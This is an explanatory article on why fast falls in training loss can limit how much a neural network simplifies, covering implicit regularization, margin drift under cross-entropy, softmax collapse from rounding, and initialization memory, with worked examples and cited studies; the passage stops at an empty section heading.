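# Why a fast fall in training loss can stop a neural network from becoming simpler

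## Fitting, simplifying and the argument about timing

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it. It takes an input x, say the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, say a score for each of ten possible labels. The adjustable numbers are the weights, or parameters, and the notation f(x; θ) keeps them apart from the input, with θ standing for the whole list. The calculation runs in layers. A network with two layers computes

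f(x; θ) = W₂ a(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants (which also belong to θ), and a is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice for a is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Deeper networks repeat the pattern.

Training is the search for values of θ that make the network's outputs agree with the training data, a collection of examples with their right answers. The search starts from random initialization, in which a random number generator sets the weights at a scale the engineer chooses. An untrained network therefore already computes a function, but an arbitrary one that doesn't depend on the data. The argument about timing concerns how much of that function remains when training ends.

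### Error, loss and the training step

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Training loss is the continuous quantity that training lowers, and it also depends on how far off each output is. For a network that assigns probabilities to labels, the usual loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability on the right label. If p is 0.6 on every example, the training error is zero and the loss is 0.51. If p rises to 0.99, the error is still zero, but the loss drops to 0.01. Interpolation is the point at which the network fits every training example. When the correct answers are numbers instead of labels, the loss is usually the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, so an exact fit means a loss of zero.

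Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope tells how fast the loss L would rise if that weight went up a little. Every step moves all the weights against their slopes:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)).

The multiplier η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes a lot of computation, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random subset called a mini-batch. The number of examples in the mini-batch is the batch size, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and a batch size of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps. Mini-batches differ by chance, so SGD follows a noisy path. Theorists often remove the noise and the discrete steps by studying gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent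 approaches as the learning rate goes to zero.

Weight decay adds the term −ηλθ to each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay. This shrinks every weight by the same small fraction. For plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where the squared norm ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

### Many curves through three points

Suppose we fit a cubic curve, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³, to the three data points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The parabola x² passes through all three, and so does x² + c(x³ − x) for any value of c, because x³ − x is zero at −1, 0 and 1. The cubic has four coefficients but the points impose only three constraints, so the data leave c undetermined. The choice of c still strongly affects the curve between the points. At x = 0.5, the parabola predicts 0.25, while the curve with c = 10 predicts −3.5.

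The starting coefficients determine which value of c gradient descent reaches. At these three inputs x³ equals x, so the loss has the same slope for a₃ as for a₁. Every step therefore changes the two coefficients by the same amount, and their difference stays constant. Training that starts with all coefficients at zero ends at the parabola, while training that starts from a₁ = −10 and a₃ = 10, with the other two at zero, ends at the curve with c = 10. With a squared-error loss (half the sum of the squared misses) and a learning rate of 0.1, two hundred steps bring either curve to within a ten-thousandth of all three points. From then on the loss is practically zero, and further training does not remove the wiggle in the second curve.

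This is a special case of a general theorem, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves for any linear model with more coefficients than data points. Gradient descent moves the coefficients only in directions that change the predictions on the training data. It therefore reaches the exact fit with the smallest norm when it starts at zero. From any other start, it keeps the part of the starting point that has no effect on those predictions.

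Adding weight decay with λ = 0.001 makes the difference between a₃ and a₁ shrink by one part in ten thousand at each step. In the 200 steps it takes to fit the points, c falls only from 10 to about 9.8. It takes about 10,000 steps for c to fall to 3.7 and 46,000 to fall to 0.1. The curve ends up very close to the parabola but misses the points by about a thousandth.

Real networks have far more spare capacity than the cubic. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image-recognition network, a version of Inception with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images and 85.75 percent on new ones. They then replaced all the labels with random ones and trained it again. It still reached 100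 percent on the training images, but only 9.78 percent on new ones, about what guessing would give. A network that can fit 50,000 arbitrary labels could also fit the true labels in ways that are useless on new photographs, so something other than the fit to the training data must explain why it usually doesn't.

### Explicit and implicit regularization

Regularization is anything that favours some solutions over others for reasons other than how well they fit. Explicit regularization is a preference the engineer writes into the objective or the update, such as weight decay. Implicit regularization comes from the training procedure itself, with no penalty in the loss. In the cubic example, weight decay explicitly pulled c toward zero, while gradient descent starting from zero reached c = 0 implicitly, without any penalty.

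Explicit and implicit regularization often have the same effect. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the penalty that, if added to the loss, would lead to the same weights as the unpenalized procedure. With this method they recovered the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for gradient descent stopped early. In Inception, explicit regularization played a minor part. Without data augmentation, Zhang and colleagues measured 86.03 percent accuracy on new images with weight decay and 85.75 percent without it. Most of the selection among possible solutions in that network was implicit or came from its architecture.

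Implicit regularization depends on how the weights enter the function, even when the set of available functions hardly changes. Zhao considers a linear model in which each coefficient is the square of a weight. A coefficient near zero moves very slowly, since its speed is proportional to its size. If the weights start tiny, training ends at the nonnegative fit with the smallest sum of coefficients, which tends to be sparse, meaning that most coefficients are zero. Training the coefficients directly gives the fit with the smallest sum of squares instead, which usually leaves many of them nonzero. So "simpler" can mean a smaller norm or fewer active parts, and a fit that is simpler in one sense may not be simpler in the other. Whether either preference improves predictions depends on the data.

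### The four premises

The argument about timing puts these pieces in an order.

1. Fitting is fast and simplifying is slow.
2. What drives simplification weakens as the training loss falls.
3. Whatever the network still retains of its starting point when the drive is gone stays in the final network.
4. So the faster the loss falls, the less training simplifies the network.

Premise 1 divides training into a fitting phase, which lowers the loss, and a simplification phase, which moves the network toward a simpler function. The phases may overlap. In the cubic with weight decay, one phase lasts more than a hundred times as long as the other.

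The reasoning behind premise 2 is easiest to see in SGD with a squared loss and one example per step. Each step is then −η(f(x) − y)∇f(x), where y is the right answer. Because the step is multiplied by the error f(x) − y, it is zero for every example once the network fits them all exactly. At that point, both the descent and the random noise in SGD stop. If that noise is what simplifies the network, the simplification stops too.

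Premise 3 is about initialization memory, the degree to which the trained network still depends on its random starting weights. The wiggle in the cubic without weight decay is an example of this memory, and it remains because nothing acts on it.

Premise 4 follows from the other three, but it is listed separately because one can test it directly by changing the speed of fitting and looking at the result. To see what it predicts, suppose the drive toward simplicity is proportional to the loss, and the loss falls as L₀e^(−kt), where L₀ is its starting value and k is the rate. The total drive over training is then proportional to L₀/k, so a loss that falls twice as fast produces half as much simplification. In the extreme case, called early loss collapse, the training loss falls to near zero before the slower changes to the network have had much effect, and the final network is mostly a fitted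 version of its random start.

### Proofs, experiments and conjectures

The four premises are not equally well supported. Proofs exist mostly for small models, and Rudoler and colleagues note that rigorous analysis has generally covered only simple tasks, shallow or linear networks and noiseless training. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a mathematical review, lists two traits of real networks that a useful small model has to keep: infinitely many perfect fits, and a function built by composing or multiplying weights. The most popular such model is the diagonal linear network. Its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but each coefficient is a product of two weights (or a difference of two squares), which is enough to make small coefficients change slowly, as in Zhao's example.

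A theorem supports premise 1 beyond such models. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that gradient flow with very weak weight decay first follows the path it would take with none, until it reaches a set of weights where the loss is stationary. At a time of order 1/λ, it begins to drift along that set toward a smaller norm. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that the path without weight decay stays bounded. The second assumption excludes classification tasks that the network can separate perfectly, because the weights then grow forever. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy on new data. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, found the same two stages for large starting weights, using a heuristic calculation that they checked against simulations. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase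 Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, propose that deep networks in general go through a rapid curve-fitting phase and then a slower compression phase. This hypothesis has experimental support on small algorithmic tasks.

Premise 2 combines an exact result with a conjecture. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) showed that, for any network, SGD on a squared loss is identical to full gradient descent with random errors added to the labels at each step, and that the variance of those errors is proportional to the current training loss. The claim that this noise makes the network simpler is a theorem only for diagonal linear networks. For deeper architectures, Andriushchenko and colleagues call it a conjecture, though their experiments support it. Weight decay's pull, −λθ, contains no error term and does not fade as the fit improves,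 so the theorem behind premise 1 and the results behind premise 2 concern different forces.

The cubic was the purest example of premise 3, which has been proved for linear models. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses a continuous-time version of Adam, a widely used variant of SGD that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, on linear networks one unit wide. With three or more layers and a constant learning rate, the direction in which the weights settle depends on where they started, even as the loss goes to zero. In deep networks the evidence is experimental. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with SGD at a low learning rate, changing only the scale of the random starting weights. The network reached more than 99.5 percent accuracy on the training images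 at every scale, but its accuracy on new images differed by up to 26.5 percentage points.

The clearest support for premise 4 comes from diagonal linear networks. *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) proves for a continuous-time model of SGD that "the slower the convergence, the better the bias". Nishiyama and Imaizumi obtained a related trade-off without any noise, in which smaller starting weights make the loss fall more slowly but lead to sparser solutions that predict better. But the starting scale controls both the speed and the outcome there, so the trade-off by itself does not show that speed is the cause.

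For deep networks, premise 4 is still a conjecture, though some experiments support it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the longer a large learning rate kept the loss from falling, the sparser the network's internal features became. In experiments by Das and colleagues, the influence of the starting weights faded as total regularization, both explicit and implicit, accumulated during training, and the number of epochs was a poor predictor of this fading. They present their formulas for the accumulated regularization as an organizing principle, not as a theorem about deep networks. If they are right, a fast fit and a slow one could produce equally simple networks, provided that enough regularization accumulates in both.

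## Zero error, low loss and a vanishing gradient

Gradient descent effectively stops only when the gradient is too small to move the weights noticeably. This can happen long after the network classifies every training example correctly and its training loss becomes small. A blunter version of premise 2, that gradient descent stops once the network fits its training data, is therefore ambiguous, because "fits" could refer to any of these three events.

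Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate and no regularization. The loss was cross-entropy, which is the −ln p of the previous section. After 400 epochs the network misclassified 0.07 percent of the training images, and the loss was 0.002. After 2,000 epochs it misclassified none, and the loss was 0.0001. The weights kept growing, and by epoch 4,000 the norm of the last layer had risen from 25.9 to 27.5 and the loss had fallen to 0.00003.

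A model can reach zero training error arbitrarily long before its gradient vanishes. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) shows this in an example that can be solved exactly. A linear model is trained with a squared loss on points whose label is the sign of their first coordinate. The second coordinate is irrelevant and has a very small variance v. The training points lie well away from the boundary between the classes, so the model soon classifies all of them correctly. Its weight on the second coordinate should be zero, but each step only multiplies that weight by 1 − ηv, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and v = 0.001, the weight takes 10,000 steps to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. If the weight starts out large, the model meanwhile misclassifies test points near the boundary. The loss never reaches zero, because a linear model cannot output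 exactly +1 or −1 at points of different sizes. The gradient still vanishes eventually, so a vanishing gradient does not require a small loss.

### Squared loss has an end point

For a squared loss, the reasoning behind premise 2 is exact, and plain gradient descent and SGD both stop at interpolation. Gradient descent strictly only approaches this point, but in a linear model such as the cubic, the misses shrink by at least a constant factor per step. The distance the weights still have to move is proportional to the misses, and therefore to the square root of the loss. When the loss is 10⁻¹⁰, the remaining distance is on the order of 10⁻⁵ however long training continues, so the weights have effectively stopped.

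### Cross-entropy has none

Cross-entropy, by contrast, never reaches zero at any finite output, because −ln p is zero only at p = 1. Soudry and colleagues showed that for linear models, when some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, the gradient is nonzero at all finite weights.

An example with two weights is enough to see the consequences. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with positive outputs for class A and negative outputs for class B, and let the only training example be the point (1, 0) in class A. The margin m is the amount by which the output favours the right class, which here is just w₁. The probability on the right class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Under gradient flow the margin obeys

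dm/dt = e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ e^(−m),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Rearranging gives e^m dm ≈ dt, so e^m ≈ t and m ≈ ln t. The margin is about 6.9 at t = 10³ and 13.8 at t = 10⁶. The loss and the gradient both fall as 1/t. That is a steep decline, but the steps still add up without limit, since every doubling of the training time adds another 0.69 to the margin.

The other weight, w₂, never moves, because x₂ is zero in the training example. Suppose it starts at 10 while w₁ starts at 0. Under a squared loss with a target of 1, training would end at the weights (1, 10), which are mostly starting point. Under cross-entropy w₂ also stays at 10, but w₁ keeps growing, and the class of a new point depends only on the direction of the weight vector. The direction slowly turns toward (1, 0):

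| Time t | w₁ | Training loss | Angle to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 6.9 | 10⁻³ | 55° |
| 10⁶ | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 36° |
| 10¹² | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² | 20° |
| 10²⁴⁹ | 573 | 10⁻²⁴⁹ | 1° |

The new point (1, −1) has the output w₁ − 10, so the model puts it in class B until w₁ passes 10, at t ≈ 22,000, and then in class A. By then the loss is down to 0.00005, and the model has classified the training example correctly since the first step. If w₂ had started at 30, the switch would have come at t ≈ 10¹³. Training under cross-entropy therefore leaves w₂ at its starting value, and the time w₁ takes to exceed it is exponential in that value.

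### The drift toward the maximum margin

The direction (1, 0) is the maximum-margin solution of this small problem. A maximum-margin solution puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Equivalently, it is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent turns the weights toward this direction because an example with margin m contributes to the gradient with a strength of about e^(−m). An example whose margin is larger by 5 contributes about 150 times less, so late in training the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples nearest the boundary.

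Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear models. If the data are linearly separable, the learning rate is constant and small enough, and the loss has an exponential tail, then from any starting point

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin vector and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting weights are part of ρ(t), and their influence on the direction shrinks as 1/ln t. The loss falls as 1/t, so it has to become exponentially small before the direction is close to its limit. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to constant learning rates too large for the loss to fall smoothly. For deep networks whose output scales as a power of the weights, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) has a weaker counterpart, in which the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions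 for a maximum margin but need not be the best one.

The drift is a simplification in the specific sense that the network has a smaller norm for the same margin. It is also linked to performance on new data, because standard bounds imply that predictors with a large margin generalize well, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains.

Larger steps can restore the speed of the drift. If we divide the learning rate by the loss in the two-weight example, the equation becomes dm/dt ≈ 1, and the margin grows in proportion to t instead of ln t. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin* used such a schedule to keep networks' weights moving after the networks had fitted their data. For linear models with an exponential loss, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that steps of this kind make the margin converge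 at a rate of (ln t)/√t instead of 1/ln t. Rescaling doesn't help in this way with a squared loss, because rescaling small steps changes only how fast the weights move along their path, and that path ends at interpolation.

An experiment in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the slowdown is reversible in deep networks too. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on addition modulo 117. Almost every run lasted a million steps but fitted the training data within about the first 1,000. Raising the step size relative to the size of the weights, even late in training, made the network's internal features change again and led it to perform well on new data.

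### How low the loss has to go

In the two-weight example, the wait grew exponentially with the starting weight. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found a similar relation in diagonal linear networks. They used the loss e^(−m), which nearly equals cross-entropy at large margins. Each coefficient in their network is u₊^D − u₋^D, where D is the number of layers and u₊ and u₋ both start at α. The network therefore starts as the zero function for any α, but α changes how it learns.

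While the coefficients are small compared with α^D, the weights have barely changed relative to their size, and all coefficients respond to the gradient equally fast. In this lazy regime, the network acts like a linear model and moves toward the fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Once the coefficients outgrow α^D, large ones move faster than small ones. This is the rich regime, where internal features change, and a two-layer network moves toward a sparse fit, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values.

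So the coefficients have to reach about α^D before the late preference appears, and they grow only as fast as the margin, which is roughly ln(1/L) at a loss of L. Moroshko and colleagues proved that the network leaves the lazy regime when ln(1/L) is of the order of α^D, which means the loss is exponentially small in α^D.

A two-layer network with α = 100 and three training points left the lazy regime only when the loss fell to about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. With α = 1, it came close to the sparse limit only at a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 64-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a standard program could not represent either loss. Moroshko and colleagues write of "ridiculous training accuracies", and they normalized the gradient by the loss to speed up their simulations.

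A network that stops earlier may still end up away from the lazy extreme. For large α, stopping at a loss of L provably gives a preference between the two extremes, at a position that depends on α^D/ln(1/L). Under a squared loss, the corresponding quantity is α^D, which doesn't change during training. Training longer with cross-entropy therefore has much the same effect as starting from a smaller scale, but the effect is weak, since going from a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ only halves the quantity. The proof also requires the examples nearest to the boundary to stay the same late in training, and some simulations that broke this condition departed from the predicted path. With more layers or a smaller α, the loss did not have to be as low, although a network that starts very close to zero can take a long time to begin learning.

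### When rounding makes the halt real

A real classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the correct class this gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the same formula as before, where m is now the margin over all the other classes combined. The analysis so far assumes exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits. Once m passes about 17, adding e^(−m) to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is p − 1, the gradient on the correct logit.

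*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the threshold as 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. In the two-weight example, a program that computes the gradient as p − 1 in bfloat16 would stop updating the weights at t ≈ 245. The point (1, −1) changes class only at a margin of 10, so it would stay in the wrong class forever.

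Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named the effect softmax collapse and showed that it can stop a network from generalizing. Their main task was addition modulo 113, in which the network sees two numbers and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trains on a fraction of the 12,769 possible pairs. With 40 percent of the pairs and no weight decay, a small network fitted the training data but did no better than chance on the rest. With larger training sets, it began to generalize but stopped improving when collapse set in. This happened earliest in 16-bit arithmetic and latest in 64-bit. Prieto and colleagues also took a network that was starting to generalize and removed the gradient on the correct classes from epoch 6,000 on, and learning stopped in much the same way.

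Margins get this large because there is an easy way to lower the loss. Once every training example is right, multiplying all the logits by the same factor lowers the loss without changing a single prediction, and in many networks scaling up the weights does exactly that. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. They tried two remedies:

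- StableMax replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly. With it, the network generalized on 40 percent of the pairs without weight decay, where even 64-bit arithmetic had failed.
- ⊥Grad removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps.

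StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, so it does not cleanly test the effect of rounding. Its loss falls as a power of the logits instead of exponentially, and Nacson and colleagues showed that gradient descent does not reach the maximum-margin solution for losses with such heavy tails. Barron and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by rewriting the ordinary cross-entropy so that the program never loses e^(−m) by adding it to 1. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, the standard and corrected versions both reached 61 percent test accuracy. At about step 1,250, the standard version hit the 32-bit threshold and fell to 23 percent, while the corrected version rose to 85 percent.

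In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain what causes that fall. Rounding removes the gradient on the correct class but leaves the tiny gradients on the wrong classes, so the gradients no longer sum to zero across classes as they would in exact arithmetic. The average weight vector of the last layer and the average of its inputs then push each other in opposite directions, and under idealized assumptions both grow exponentially. Eventually some examples drop back below the threshold and their gradient returns. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which is very small by then, so the weights jump and the loss spikes. Liu and colleagues saw such spikes in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four architectures, but not with a fifth, ResNet18. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes.

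Plain SGD has another rounding problem, which Prieto and colleagues also measured. An update that is too small relative to its weight leaves the weight unchanged, even if the gradient is accurate. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ in the two-weight example would therefore stop changing near 9.95, just short of the required 10. Adam largely avoids this because it scales up small gradients.

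It is less clear how much of this matters outside small arithmetic tasks. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights and found that about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. These tokens were highly predictable, and the model continued to learn from the others. Barron and colleagues say margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The remedies have had mixed results outside arithmetic tasks. Prieto and colleagues measured 87.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with StableMax and 87.2 percent with the ordinary softmax. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, accuracy was 65.9 percent with StableMax and 69.3 percent with the ordinary softmax. ⊥Grad raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, from 60.0 to 62.7 percent and made little difference on ImageNet. Softmax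 collapse does not appear to have been what limited these networks' accuracy.

### Training past zero error

Training well past zero error was already common practice when Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this period the terminal phase in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The phase begins when the training error first reaches zero, and the loss continues toward zero during it. They trained three architectures on seven image datasets with cross-entropy and found that the last layer's inputs for all training images of a class converged to a single point, while the points for different classes spread out at equal distances and angles. They called this neural collapse, which is unrelated to softmax collapse.

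The structure changed a great deal, but accuracy changed much less. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the median gain in accuracy on new images was 0.35 percentage points. Three of the 21 combinations of network and dataset got worse, one of them by 2.7 points. Papyan and colleagues also used weight decay throughout and cut the learning rate twice, so their runs do not isolate the effect of the cross-entropy gradient. The unregularized run by Soudry and colleagues isolates it better, and there the error on held-out images fell only from 9.1 percent at epoch 400 to 8.9 percent at epoch 4,000. The loss on the same images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, because larger weights also make the network more confident in its wrong predictions.

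Later work has weakened the link between the terminal phase and good generalization. In a literature review, Liu and colleagues cite proofs that neural collapse is an optimum of cross-entropy even without weight decay, but also evidence that networks can generalize without neural collapse. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (2020) tested a method called flooding, which keeps the training loss from settling below a chosen level. At the level that gave the best validation accuracy, the network often still classified every training example correctly. Reducing the loss further toward zero might therefore have harmed those networks, although reaching zero training error did not.

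### Which losses stop and which slow down

With a squared loss, the weights stop changing completely once the network interpolates the training data, unless weight decay, fresh label noise or another force keeps moving them. The same is true of cross-entropy with label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1, say at 0.9. The network can then match the target with finite logits, and the gradient is zero when it does. Prieto and colleagues found that label smoothing prevented softmax collapse but also kept the network from generalizing fully, which they attributed to a bias that label smoothing itself introduces.

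With ordinary cross-entropy on separable data, training slows greatly but stops only when rounding eliminates the gradient or the update. Premise 3 therefore needs a qualification, because whatever the network retains from its starting point loses influence even if nothing removes it. How much influence remains depends on the scale of the starting weights. A training loss of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to margins of about 9. If the starting weights contribute much less than that to the outputs, their influence is already small. If they contribute much more, later training is too slow to reduce their influence much, and the network is in nearly the same position as under a squared loss.

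## What a trained network keeps from its starting weights

Das and colleagues measure initialization memory by training the same network from several starting scales. They average the test accuracy over random seeds at each scale and subtract the lowest average from the highest. A result of zero means the scale no longer affects accuracy, but the weights may still differ, and so may the outputs on untested inputs. Memory in the function is therefore distinct from memory in the weights. According to Premise 3, such memory can be permanent, and two examples small enough to solve by hand show how.

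### A direction the data do not constrain

Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly, and the smallest such pair is (1, 1). The loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² has the same slope with respect to each weight, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If training starts at (3, 1), the sum has to fall from 4 to 2, so each weight falls by 1 and training ends at (2, 0).

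That end point is the smallest solution (1, 1) plus a leftover of (1, −1). Moving the weights along (1, −1) raises one as much as it lowers the other. This doesn't change the output at the training point, so the loss has no slope in that direction. At the new point (1, −1), the untrained model outputs 3 − 1 = 2. The trained model still outputs 2 there, and would after any amount of further training, whereas the smallest solution would output 0.

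Directions like (1, −1) make up the null space of the data, and the wiggle in the cubic curve also lay in a null space. The point (2, 0) is also the exact fit closest to (3, 1). Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that gradient flow on a linear model with a squared loss always ends at the exact fit closest to the starting weights if all weights share one learning rate.

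Weight decay shrinks the leftover, even though fitting the data does not. With λ = 0.01, the misfit shrinks as about e^(−2t) and the leftover as e^(−0.01t), where t is again the learning rate times the number of steps. The misfit therefore falls by 99 percent by about t = 2.3, and the leftover by about t = 460.

A faster fit does not weaken this pull. Suppose we double the numbers in the example, so that the point is (2, 2) and the answer is 4. The same weights still fit, but the misfit now shrinks roughly as e^(−8t), four times as fast as before. After 460 units of time, the leftover has shrunk by 99 percent in both versions. Speed matters only if it determines when training ends. If we stop each run once 99 percent of the misfit is gone, the leftover has shrunk by 0.6 percent in the fast run and 2.3 percent in the slow one.

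### A conserved imbalance

The other example is a network with one weight in each of two layers. Its output is abx, and the loss is (ab − 1)², so any pair with ab = 1 fits exactly. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = −2(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −2(ab − 1)a.

So a² and b² both change at the rate −4(ab − 1)ab, and their difference D = a² − b², called the imbalance, never changes. Das and colleagues use this to calculate the final size of the weights. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)², a² + b² = √(D² + 4) when ab = 1. The smallest possible value is 2, reached only when the pair is balanced (D = 0).

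| Start (a, b) | Imbalance D | Time to remove 99% of the misfit | End (a, b) | Final a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0.53 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| (1.41, 1.41) | 0 | 0.98 | (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 2.65 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 |

All three runs end with the same function, f(x) = x, so the memory here is entirely in the weights.

The product ab approaches 1 at a rate proportional to a² + b², so large weights fit quickly whether or not they are balanced, while the final size depends only on the imbalance. The runs from (2, 0) and (0.1, 0) are consistent with premise 4, because the larger start fits five times faster and keeps more of its starting point, but the two starts also differ in imbalance. The balanced start (1.41, 1.41) has the same size as (2, 0) and is equally far from the right output. It fits almost three times as fast as (0.1, 0) and still ends at the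 smallest solution. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth makes the run from (2, 0) take as long as the run from (0.1, 0), but under gradient flow it follows the same path and ends at the same point. Starting scale, imbalance and speed are easy to confuse because a typical experiment changes them all at once.

The conservation law comes from a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes such conserved quantities as a link between a network's starting point and the solution it reaches.<br>

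The 2025 paper adds that any condition these quantities satisfy at the start of gradient flow remains true throughout. Das and colleagues prove a corresponding law for linear networks of any depth, with one conserved imbalance for each pair of neighbouring layers.

Real training takes finite steps, and these erode the imbalance. For the two-weight network, the formula that Das and colleagues derive reduces to

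D(new) = D(old) × (1 − 4η²L),

where η is the learning rate and L the current loss. This is premise 2 in an exact form, because the erosion is proportional to the loss and stops when the loss reaches zero. It is also very weak at small learning rates. With η = 0.01, a run from (2, 0) loses only about a quarter of a percent of its imbalance before it fits. In a simulation by Das and colleagues that started at (1, 6), where D is −35, gradient descent with η = 0.01 left D close to −35, while η = 0.04 brought it to about −3 within 20 steps. Adam breaks the law more strongly, because its steps do not follow the plain gradient. With the full data at every step, it moved D from −35 to about −27, but then the gradient vanished and D stopped changing.

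Weight decay shrinks the imbalance in proportion to e^(−2λt), whatever the loss. With λ = 0.01, it removes 99 percent of the imbalance in about 230 units of time. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same rate for tensor networks, which multiply arrays of weights together in arbitrary wiring patterns. If the wiring has no loops, the balanced solution is also the smallest one.

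### The lazy regime

If the two-weight network starts at (10, 0), it ends at about (10.0005, 0.1). The slope of the output with respect to b is ax, and a hardly changes, so the network behaves throughout training like a linear model with a fixed slope. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2019) calls this lazy training. Researchers had already found it in extremely wide networks, and the paper showed that it results from scale and can occur in almost any model with adjustable parameters.

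Their argument multiplies a network's output by a factor α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount. Over such a short distance, the slopes ∇f barely change, and the network stays close to its linearization,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. This is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of x. Chizat and colleagues proved that if the output starts at zero, the weights move a distance of order 1/α, and the output differs from that of the linearized model by an amount of the same order. For general smooth losses the proof covers a fixed stretch of training. For a squared loss it covers all of training, provided the linearized model can fit any set of answers, and the loss then falls exponentially. So a network can reach a loss of practically zero while its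 weights stay almost where they began.

For a squared loss, a sufficient condition for laziness is that

κ = (misfit at the start) × (curvature of the output) / (slope of the output)²

is much smaller than 1, where slope and curvature refer to changes in the weights. In the two-weight network κ is |ab − 1|/(a² + b²), which is 0.01 at (10, 0), 0.25 at (2, 0) and 100 at (0.1, 0). Large weights alone do not guarantee a small κ, because they can also make the starting output large. The balanced start (7.07, 7.07) is as large as (10, 0), but its output is 50 and its κ is about 0.5.

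Width can have the same effect as scale. In a two-layer network with m hidden neurons and random starting weights, dividing the summed output by √m makes the network lazy as m grows. If the sum is divided by m instead, the neurons' weights keep changing during training even in the limit of infinite width.

### The random function inside the final one

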